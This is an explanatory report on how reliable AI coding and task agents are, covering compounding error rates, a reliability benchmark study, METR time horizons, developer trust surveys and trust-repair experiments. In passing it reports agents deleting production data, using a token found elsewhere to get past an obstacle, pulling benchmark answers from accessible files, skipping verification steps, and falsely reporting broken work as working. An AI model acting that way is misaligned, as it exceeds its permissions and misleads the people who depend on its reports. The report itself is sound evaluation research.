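OverEager-Bench ran each pairing of harness and model about once on each of its 500 scenarios. One run per scenario is enough for an average, but it can't show how consistent an agent is. Success rates on most benchmarks have the same limitation. A company that wants an agent to update its customer database every night needs to know how likely the agent is to run for a week without failing.

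### How small error rates compound

If every run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* runs in a row all succeed with probability *p*^*k*. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Researchers write this measure as pass^k, which is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The same agent has a pass@5 of 99.999%. That figure is useful when an agent writes a function five times and tests can identify a version that works. It means little for a change to a live database, because the first attempt already alters the data.

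The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 70 steps without an error in about half of its runs (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), and a single coding request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

An error doesn't always ruin a run. When a mistyped command returns an error message, the agent reads it and usually writes a better command next. If the agent in this example repaired four out of five of its errors, the chance of finishing 70 steps with no lasting mistake would rise to 87% (0.998⁷⁰). Error correction helps least with the most serious production errors, since an agent that notices it has deleted the wrong storage volume may have no way to restore it. One error can also cause others, as when Gemini CLI moved Anuraag Gupta's files to a folder it had apparently failed to create.

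An agent's chance of success also varies from task to task. An agent that always completes 90 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other ten has a 90% success rate, and it succeeds five times in a row on 90% of the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance on every task has the same average success rate but succeeds five times in a row on only 59% of them. Most real agents fall between these two cases, and the average success rate alone doesn't show where.

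### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

To measure these differences, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

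Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory (two metrics) | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, and in the same order |
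| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same, after changes to formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same, on reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
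| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are |

#### Outcome consistency and its correction

Outcome consistency is an average over *T* tasks, where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent completed a given task:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

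An agent can score high on outcome consistency by consistently failing. In the score table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, almost as high as the top-ranked agent's 0.83. This makes sense if the aim is to separate reliability from capability, but a team choosing an agent has to consider both accuracy and consistency.

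The preprint's consistency formula overestimated the spread between runs by a factor of 1.25 when there were five runs. Any task with mixed outcomes therefore got a negative score, which the formula raised to 0, so four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split. Four readers independently reported the error, and the published paper uses the corrected formula. Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore too low.

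The corrected version slightly overstates consistency. An agent whose runs were pure coin flips would average 0.2 over five runs, because some tasks would split four to one or even come out unanimous by luck. The Princeton researchers explain that the metric should describe the runs they observed, but someone deciding whether to deploy an agent is more interested in future runs.

#### The safety score

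The safety score described earlier combines the two safety metrics. A medium-harm violation has a severity of 0.5, and only the worst violation in a task counts:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The agent ranked second in the tracker has a compliance of 0.94 and a harm score of 0.47, so its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53 ≈ 0.97. Despite this high score, the agent broke a rule in about one task in 17, with an average severity just above medium.

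A language model judges the violations, which adds some uncertainty. On τ-bench, the violations include unauthorized changes and skipped identity checks, but the most common is charging or refunding the wrong amount. The scores are therefore not comparable with the rates of out-of-scope actions in the coding benchmarks.

### How far reliability has lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

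| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The better agent's accuracy is 58 percentage points higher than the worse one's, and its reliability is only 18 points higher, but the two scales are not directly comparable. Even the worst agent scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because nearly every agent scores above 0.9 for robustness. The contrast is milder in relative terms, since the better agent has 70% fewer failures than the worse one and its reliability score is 58% closer to perfect.

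However, the scale also counts some of the gain in accuracy as a gain in reliability. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in reliability, and the overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which rises with accuracy. An agent that always declared itself 100% confident would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, even though its stated confidence would not distinguish its successes from its failures.

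Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent can tell when it has failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent in the table, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54. Asking that agent whether it is sure would be almost useless for deciding which of its results to check.

Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. This is harmless for many tasks, but in a live system, an agent that deletes a database before backing it up can lose the data. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to approach a task.

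Some agents did worse when a request was reworded than when a tool failed. The good scores for handling faults call for caution, because the metric measures only whether the agent still finished the task. The PocketOS agent responded to an obstacle by using a token it had found elsewhere. A workaround like that would not lower an agent's score if the task succeeded.

#### What the study leaves out

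Neither benchmark involves changing production code or infrastructure. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample, so each task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and plan to test Claude Code and Codex later. They also removed most of the deliberate randomness from models that allow it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

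While revising the paper, the team found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks from a file they had access to or from websites that host copies. The team blocked both sources before producing the final results.

A larger problem now is that the study predates the latest models. The newest it includes from OpenAI and Anthropic are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether reliability has improved in the past few months.

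### Time horizons and the 50% threshold

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that an agent can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first complete each task, and their times are used to measure its difficulty. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours without a mistake.

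In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 50% success threshold is useful for comparing models, but few people would accept a 50% chance of success for a change to a payroll system. METR also calculates horizons at 80%, which are much shorter. When METR published its report on GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

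METR gives no time horizon for a 99% success rate, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve that far would put the horizon at about 30 seconds, which is too speculative to rely on but illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a smooth curve fits poorly in that range.

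METR's data also show that an agent's success depends heavily on the task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Users can therefore learn which tasks are safe to delegate, provided that their tasks recur often enough.

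#### How precise the horizons are

The estimates for the longest tasks are rough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, which should help. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

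A more serious concern is that the time horizons may not apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful.

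*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own research agents complete 46% of tasks that would take two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. This suggests that their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is a few hours in real research work, well below 27 hours.

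In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is even wider at 80% success. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models in a METR-style projection. That projection looks too high, since METR's measured horizon for public models is only 27 hours at the much easier 50% threshold. If the 80% horizon were shorter by the same factor as for GPT-5, it would be about five hours, still 25 times OpenAI's figure. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would lower the internal figures however good the agent was.

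### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistent score, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

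Compounding explains most of this drop. If four independent answers are each 97% likely to be right, all four will be right only 89% of the time. The lower figure still matters to users who depend on several correct answers in a row.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so 86% is not an estimate of consistency on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas coding agents work mainly with text. The models had one turn and no tools, so they couldn't learn from error messages, but they also couldn't damage anything.

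### Whether reliability has stalled

The evidence for a plateau is stronger for some aspects of reliability than for others. Rabanser and colleagues try to remove the effect of accuracy from their metrics, and the resulting scores have changed little. But a developer delegating a given task also benefits from higher accuracy. METR finds similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, so the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is also growing rapidly. If the curve relating success rate to task length were as steep for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, a 12-hour 50% horizon would imply about 94% success on the 25-minute tasks that GPT-5 completed 80% of the time, reducing failures from one in five to one in 16.

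Humanity's First Exam also fits poorly with an industry-wide plateau. The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare most closely all get at least one answer right in nearly every family, but their consistent scores range from 18.6% to 92.4%. Some of these models are small and cheap, so the range is not a trend over time, but it does show that consistency can vary greatly between models that all have the necessary ability.

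Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability alone makes agents reliable only if their accuracy is perfect. The exam results support this, since even the best models were not fully consistent on questions they could clearly answer. The agents' ability to recognize their own failures seems to have improved least. This ability matters more as failures become rarer, because people stop looking for them.

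Teams don't necessarily see fewer failures when agents become able to complete longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents its researchers use are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. If developers respond to every improvement by delegating longer jobs, agents may keep failing about as often as before, with more work at risk each time.

The horizons and the exam also don't measure what happens when a run goes wrong, which matters for production access and which Rabanser and colleagues at least try to score. METR counts a task as a failure whether the agent gave up without doing damage or deleted the database, and five or six runs per task are far too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.

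## What developers say about trust and how much they rely on agents

Developers decide how much to leave to an agent mostly from their own sessions, nearly all of which went well, and from other people's accounts of disasters. Few of them will see a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. The evidence on their trust comes from surveys, which are self-reported, and from product data, which records some of how they use agents.

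### Stack Overflow's changing question

The most quoted figures on trust come from the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. More than 49,000 people took part, and 33,244 of them answered a question about how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools". Of these, 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, and 46% distrusted it. A year earlier, 31% had distrusted it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

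Stack Overflow changed both the trust question and the answer options in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 respondents. The new question was about trust in the output of "AI tools or AI agents", and 14,304 people answered it.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
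| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable because the answer choices changed. Stack Overflow reports a huge increase from 31% (the 2025 survey itself gives 33%) to 87%, which is the total for the four 2026 answers that express some trust. But someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI output in 2025 could choose one of those answers, "when I can easily verify the output", in 2026 without having changed their mind. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would mean trust fell by ten points.

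A question about general attitudes changed less between 2025 and 2026 and is a better guide. The share of respondents with a favorable view of AI tools was above 70% in 2023 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share with an unfavorable view rose from 20% to 22%, and the share who were "very favorable" rose from 23% to 32%. However, Stack Overflow had also renamed the next answer down from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose "very favorable" instead.

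The respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. About two thirds of respondents answered the trust question in 2025 and fewer than half in 2026, and those who skipped it may be the least interested in AI. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in trust, since it licenses its data to AI companies as a way to improve it. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argues in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that adoption has moved faster than confidence and that this gap affects how quickly AI can spread.

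### Google's DORA survey

DORA, a Google research program on how software teams work, found a different trend. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that among nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 4% trusted AI a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all, which leaves 46% in the middle. *Google DORA Research* (Crouse, 2025) gives 49% for the middle answer, which would bring the total to 103%.

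In DORA's 2024 survey, 39% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code, and in 2025, 30% trusted AI a little or not at all. Distrust therefore fell by nine points in DORA's data, while it rose by 15 points in Stack Overflow's over roughly the same year. The two surveys reach different people, and trusting something "a little" isn't quite the same as distrusting it. Still, the results differ enough that neither survey should be taken as the trend among developers in general.

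DORA collected its 2025 survey answers in June and July, when agents were the least used kind of AI among its respondents, so most of them were presumably thinking of chat tools and code completion when they answered. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. Google Cloud was still offering the *2025 DORA State of AI-assisted Software Development report* (2025) in September 2026, and the report DORA published in May 2026 is about return on investment, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

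### Wrong answers and unauthorized actions

All of these questions are about output. A developer can trust an agent to write correct code and still worry that it will delete a database while doing so, or can doubt the code without worrying about deletions. Someone choosing a safeguard needs to know which worry developers have, because code review helps catch incorrect code but does little to stop an agent from deleting a database.

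In 2025 Stack Overflow asked respondents whether they agreed with six statements about agents. Most were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide (87%) and about the security and privacy of data (81%). The other four statements covered integration, learning effort, company rules and cost. None of the six mentioned an agent acting without permission. The statement about data security comes closest, but respondents could have agreed with it because they feared that an agent would delete data or that their source code would leak to a vendor.

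Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a smaller but more relevant survey of 1,100 people, conducted in late April 2026. Of the respondents, 60% block agents from making unapproved changes to systems, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. People take such precautions for several reasons, including employer requirements. The figures don't show whether they block changes with technical controls or only with written instructions, such as Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit.

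In the same survey, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a concern fell from 56% to 44%. These figures are harder to accept because they don't fit the breakdown by occupation, where at most 41% of any of the five groups shown strongly agreed about accuracy and at most 30% about security.

Developers use AI less for running production systems than for writing code, which is indirect evidence that they care about consequences as well as accuracy. In 2025, 76% had no plans to use it for deployment and monitoring, the highest figure for any of 13 tasks. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, compared with 67% who use it to generate code in areas they know well. *Developers trust AI agents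 yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) likewise reports that what reaches production still depends on manual checks. Some of the difference, though, exists because many developers never deploy anything themselves.

### Approvals, automatic approval and interruptions

Developers' use of agents has grown quickly, regardless of how their trust has changed. Between Stack Overflow's 2025 survey and April 2026, the share of its respondents who use agents at work rose from 31% to 59%, and the share who use them daily rose from 14% to 37%. DX, a company that sells measurements of engineering productivity, says in *AI in engineering* (2026) that close to 100% of developers have adopted AI and that AI writes more than half of merged code.

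Users also rarely refuse what an agent proposes. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%.

A high approval rate is only weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them. Suppose that two prompts in every hundred are for something the user would refuse after reading it properly. A user who reads every prompt properly approves 98% of them and stops both bad actions, while a user who never reads approves 100% and stops neither. Telling these users apart requires knowing how often people approve the prompts they should refuse, which Anthropic's overall rate doesn't measure.

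Most survey respondents block changes they haven't approved, but if they approve 97% of the time, how much this protects them depends on how carefully they read the changes.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks people stop checking each step as they gain experience and learn to intervene when something looks wrong.

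That may well be right, but the numbers would look similar even if users had gained no skill. A user who gets a prompt for every command can stop the agent by saying no, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once the prompts are off, the user can stop it only by interrupting. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, so anyone who gave up after an accident is missing from the experienced group.

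Interrupting an agent only helps with some mistakes. It works when the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but it would hardly have helped at PocketOS, where a single request caused the damage.

### Why people rely on tools they say they distrust

#### Approval fatigue

The best evidence for approval fatigue is that the same users who approve nearly every permission prompt still reject 39% of Claude's plans. The comparison is partly unfair, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Users probably reject many plans because they want a different design, not because they think the plan is dangerous.

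Individual cases fit this pattern too. Gaubert approved, with little scrutiny, the clean-up that deleted all his worktrees, and the developers in Salomon and colleagues' report switched off confirmations because they were slow. Those developers were more impatient than fatigued, but the remedy for both problems is for agents to ask less often and about things that matter.

#### Skill and selection

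People who use AI more also trust it more. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Daily users may have learned through practice where the tools work, but it is at least as likely that they became daily users because they already trusted the tools. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

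#### Pressure from employers

Half of the senior executives in the April survey used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, and Stack Overflow takes this as a sign that executives are driving adoption. But judging by the percentages, the executives probably numbered about 30, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2025, 28% of respondents agreed that their company had strict rules that didn't allow them to use agent tools. None of these figures shows how many developers would use agents less if the choice were entirely theirs.

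#### Benefits that outweigh the risk

It can be perfectly reasonable to rely on something that one doesn't fully trust. Take the rough rate from the public session logs, one case of hard-to-reverse damage in 1,870 sessions, and assume that each session saves a developer 20 minutes. The savings between one such case and the next come to

1,870 × 20 minutes ≈ 620 hours

On average, the developer saves time unless the damage takes more than about 15 working weeks to repair. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and the logs may understate the risk in production. The calculation also leaves out harm to others, such as the rental firms that saved no time with PocketOS's agent but couldn't find their customers' bookings on a Saturday.

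Surveys also disagree about whether AI is saving developers more time. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which 26% of developers said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. DX, however, finds that developers report saving more time every quarter. If Atlassian is right, perceived benefits shrank while use grew. Something besides benefits may be sustaining use, although a developer who saves only six hours a week still has a good reason to keep using AI.

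### What people did after an incident

After the deletion, Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again, but he kept using it once the company had made changes. Replit had begun separating development databases from production ones, so the product could no longer fail in quite the same way. He could therefore trust the set-up more while still distrusting the agent. This is only one case, and Lemkin writes about software for a living, which gives him unusual reasons to keep trying it.

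There seems to be no comparable public account of whether PocketOS kept using coding agents. Companies have mostly responded by changing controls. After the interruption involving Kiro, Amazon said it had introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Replit and Amazon both sell agents, so it is unsurprising that neither gave up on them.

Stack Overflow's surveys allow a rough comparison of Replit's use before and after the deletion. In the 2025 survey, which closed before it happened, 5% of the people asked about ready-made agents had used Replit, and 6% had used Lovable, a competing service that builds software from plain-language descriptions. By April 2026 the figures were 27% and 28%. Both had risen by 22 percentage points, even though Replit had had one of the most widely reported agent failures of the year and Lovable had not.

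This is weak evidence, because the two surveys asked different groups, and a chart published with the April results gives 35% for both products. Replit might also have grown faster without the incident. But there is no sign of a collapse in use, which should be visible even in data this rough.

### Eroding, better calibrated or separated from use

Three different things could be going on, and each would leave a different pattern if someone followed the same developers through an incident.

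| Pattern | Stated trust afterwards | Work left to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Falls for most kinds of task | Falls as well |
| Better calibration | Falls where agents often fail, holds or rises elsewhere | Shifts in the same way |
| Separation | Falls | Stays level or grows |

Stack Overflow's data from 2024 to 2025 fit separation, with distrust rising by 15 points while use of AI tools grew from 62% to 79%, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). DORA's data for that year don't show this fall in trust. No comparable trust figure exists for 2026, so nobody can say whether the gap has widened or closed. General erosion is the hardest of the three to defend, because the use of agents has grown fast and attitudes have changed little since 2025.

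In the 2026 answers, most people now say that their trust depends on the task or on whether they can check the output. A speaker in a talk published by IT Revolution, which runs conferences for technology leaders, called incomplete trust "super healthy", arguing that nobody should trust AI output either fully or not at all. That is sensible, but trust is calibrated only if it matches how often agents actually fail, and people who trust agents selectively can still trust them in the wrong situations. Nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its output, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests almost all the unsafe runs also produced the output the user wanted, so checking only the output could miss the unsafe behavior.

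Better data would combine surveys and logs for the same developers. Researchers would need to record, before and after a bad session, how much each developer says they trust the agent with particular kinds of work, what permissions they give it, which credentials they leave accessible to it, and how often they interrupt it. They would also need a similar group of developers who had no bad session, because habits and vendors' default settings are changing anyway. Researchers could test whether people still read what they approve by occasionally inserting harmless approval requests that a careful user should refuse.

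The companies that make the agents already hold most of the data on how developers' behavior changes after an agent does damage. Outsiders could start with the public session logs, which record a project's sessions in order, and check whether developers hand over smaller tasks or add more restrictions after such an incident.

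## Experiments on how trust falls and recovers after a violation

Surveys and usage data can show that trust changed over a year, but not how much one bad session contributed. Experiments let researchers stage a failure, measure trust before and after it, and vary one detail at a time, such as whether the party at fault apologizes. Most of these experiments involve job applicants, forecasting formulas or robots. The few studies of people using AI agents are recent and small.

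### Two accounts of trust

In 1995 the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is skill at the job, benevolence is concern for the trusting person's interests, and integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. A coding agent that writes a faulty database query falls short on ability. An agent that queries a database the user told it to leave alone seems to fall short on integrity, even if the query is flawless.

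Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation is mainly about whether trust matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much give it work it will get wrong, and people who trust it too little do work by hand that it would have done well. If a user trusted an agent too much before a deletion, a fall in trust afterward may be an improvement.

### People who watch an algorithm make mistakes

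People can also lose more trust than the evidence warrants. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the results of 15 predictions made by the model, themselves or both, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

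Among people who saw both sets of results, the model's average error was 23 percentiles and their own was 27, so the model was the better choice. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The same effect appeared in an online study of 1,036 people, where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

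Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as "sophisticated" and it was often far off, but they were wrong to choose the worse forecaster. It is harder to say whether a developer who abandons an agent after it deletes data is making the same mistake, since few developers know how often they would have deleted the data themselves.

A little control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions. In later studies, the size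 of the permitted adjustment did not affect people's choices, and people who could adjust the model did not lose confidence in it after it erred.

Permission prompts may have a similar effect on users of coding agents. A user who approves nearly every prompt may feel safer because they can still refuse. In the forecasting task, this feeling helped people by leading them to use a better forecaster. But if a user approves a command without reading it, the prompt would give the same reassurance without preventing the command from deleting a database. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test such approvals, so this is only a hypothesis.

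### The same tax error as incompetence or dishonesty

For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) filmed a job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentions an accusation that she understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other she did it on purpose. In a pilot study, about 70 students rated her on seven-point scales just before and just after hearing the accusation.

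| Rating | Accused of incompetence | Accused of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 5.64 → 2.68 | 5.57 → 3.68 |
| Her integrity | 5.32 → 3.51 | 5.11 → 2.14 |
| Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28 → 3.26 | 4.84 → 2.00 |
| Responsibility to give her | 3.92 → 2.40 | 3.77 → 1.96 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91 → 2.43 | 3.63 → 2.15 |

Her chance of being hired fell by 2.84 points after the accusation of dishonesty and by 2.02 after the other accusation. Kim and colleagues don't test this difference, but from their published statistics it is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Willingness to take a risk on her, however, fell by 1.48 points in both versions, even though the experiment was designed to separate the two accusations.

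The accountant then either apologized or denied the accusation. Among 200 new participants, those who had heard her accused of incompetence rated her integrity higher if she apologized (5.32) than if she denied it (4.27). After an accusation of dishonesty, denial led to higher ratings than an apology (4.39 versus 2.73). Kim and colleagues suggest that people see one poor performance as weak evidence of low ability, because skilled people sometimes perform badly, but see a confession of cheating as strong evidence of low integrity, because they assume honest people never cheat. Fuoli et al. describe later experiments on trust between people as consistent with this pattern.

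Another experiment, with 444 participants, is more relevant to agents that misreport their work. This time, participants also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty.

| The accountant was guilty of | Her response | Her integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| An honest mistake | False denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate misfiling | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
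| Deliberate misfiling | False denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When the accountant lied about an honest mistake, her integrity rating fell to the level of someone who had cheated deliberately. Lying also affected hiring much more than whether she had misfiled the return on purpose. The closest equivalent for an agent is breaking a feature and then reporting that it works, which is common in the session logs. However, the accountant lied to escape an accusation, whereas an agent usually makes the false report before anyone has complained.

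### People who use AI agents

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students gave it five everyday tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
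| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a risk. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the work was competent but regrets that the agent acted without final approval. Submitting an assignment also had high stakes but did not produce the same reaction, probably because the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student.

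However, the email was not clearly unauthorized. The instructions told students to have the agent send it, and one student admitted asking for that but still expected a last check. Students also rated the email task least successful, so disappointment with the text may explain some of the lost trust, but probably not all of it. They rated the schedule half a point less successful than the file search, yet trusted the agent almost equally on both. The email scored 0.6 points lower than the schedule on success, and trust fell by 0.75.

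The loss of trust also seems to have been limited to that one task. If the students did the tasks in the listed order, their trust was back to 3.95 on the next one. A user might likewise stop giving an agent access to a production database but still let it write tests.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) covered many more kinds of failure, identifying 23 in Reddit posts, such as exceeding the task, ignoring an instruction and continuing without making progress. Then 73 experienced users each read short scenarios covering five of these failures and rated how serious each failure was and how likely they would be to delegate again.

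Bypassing a security control, such as skipping a verification step to get unblocked, had the highest severity score, 4.24 out of 5. It also significantly reduced willingness to delegate, to 2.14, 0.90 points below the other failures. Only 17 people rated it, and five of them had experienced it.

Participants judged some false statements to be less serious. An agent that misstated which tools it had, for example by denying that it could send email, scored only 1.83 for severity. Participants considered an agent's claims to have done work it never did both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 failures, those that people expected to be harder to notice tended to be rated more serious (the rank correlation between noticeability and severity was −0.61).

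People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher. Failures may be less bad in practice than they sound in a description. But Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, so their sample is missing people who gave up on agents after a bad experience. The failures that participants remembered may also have been milder than the ones in the scenarios.

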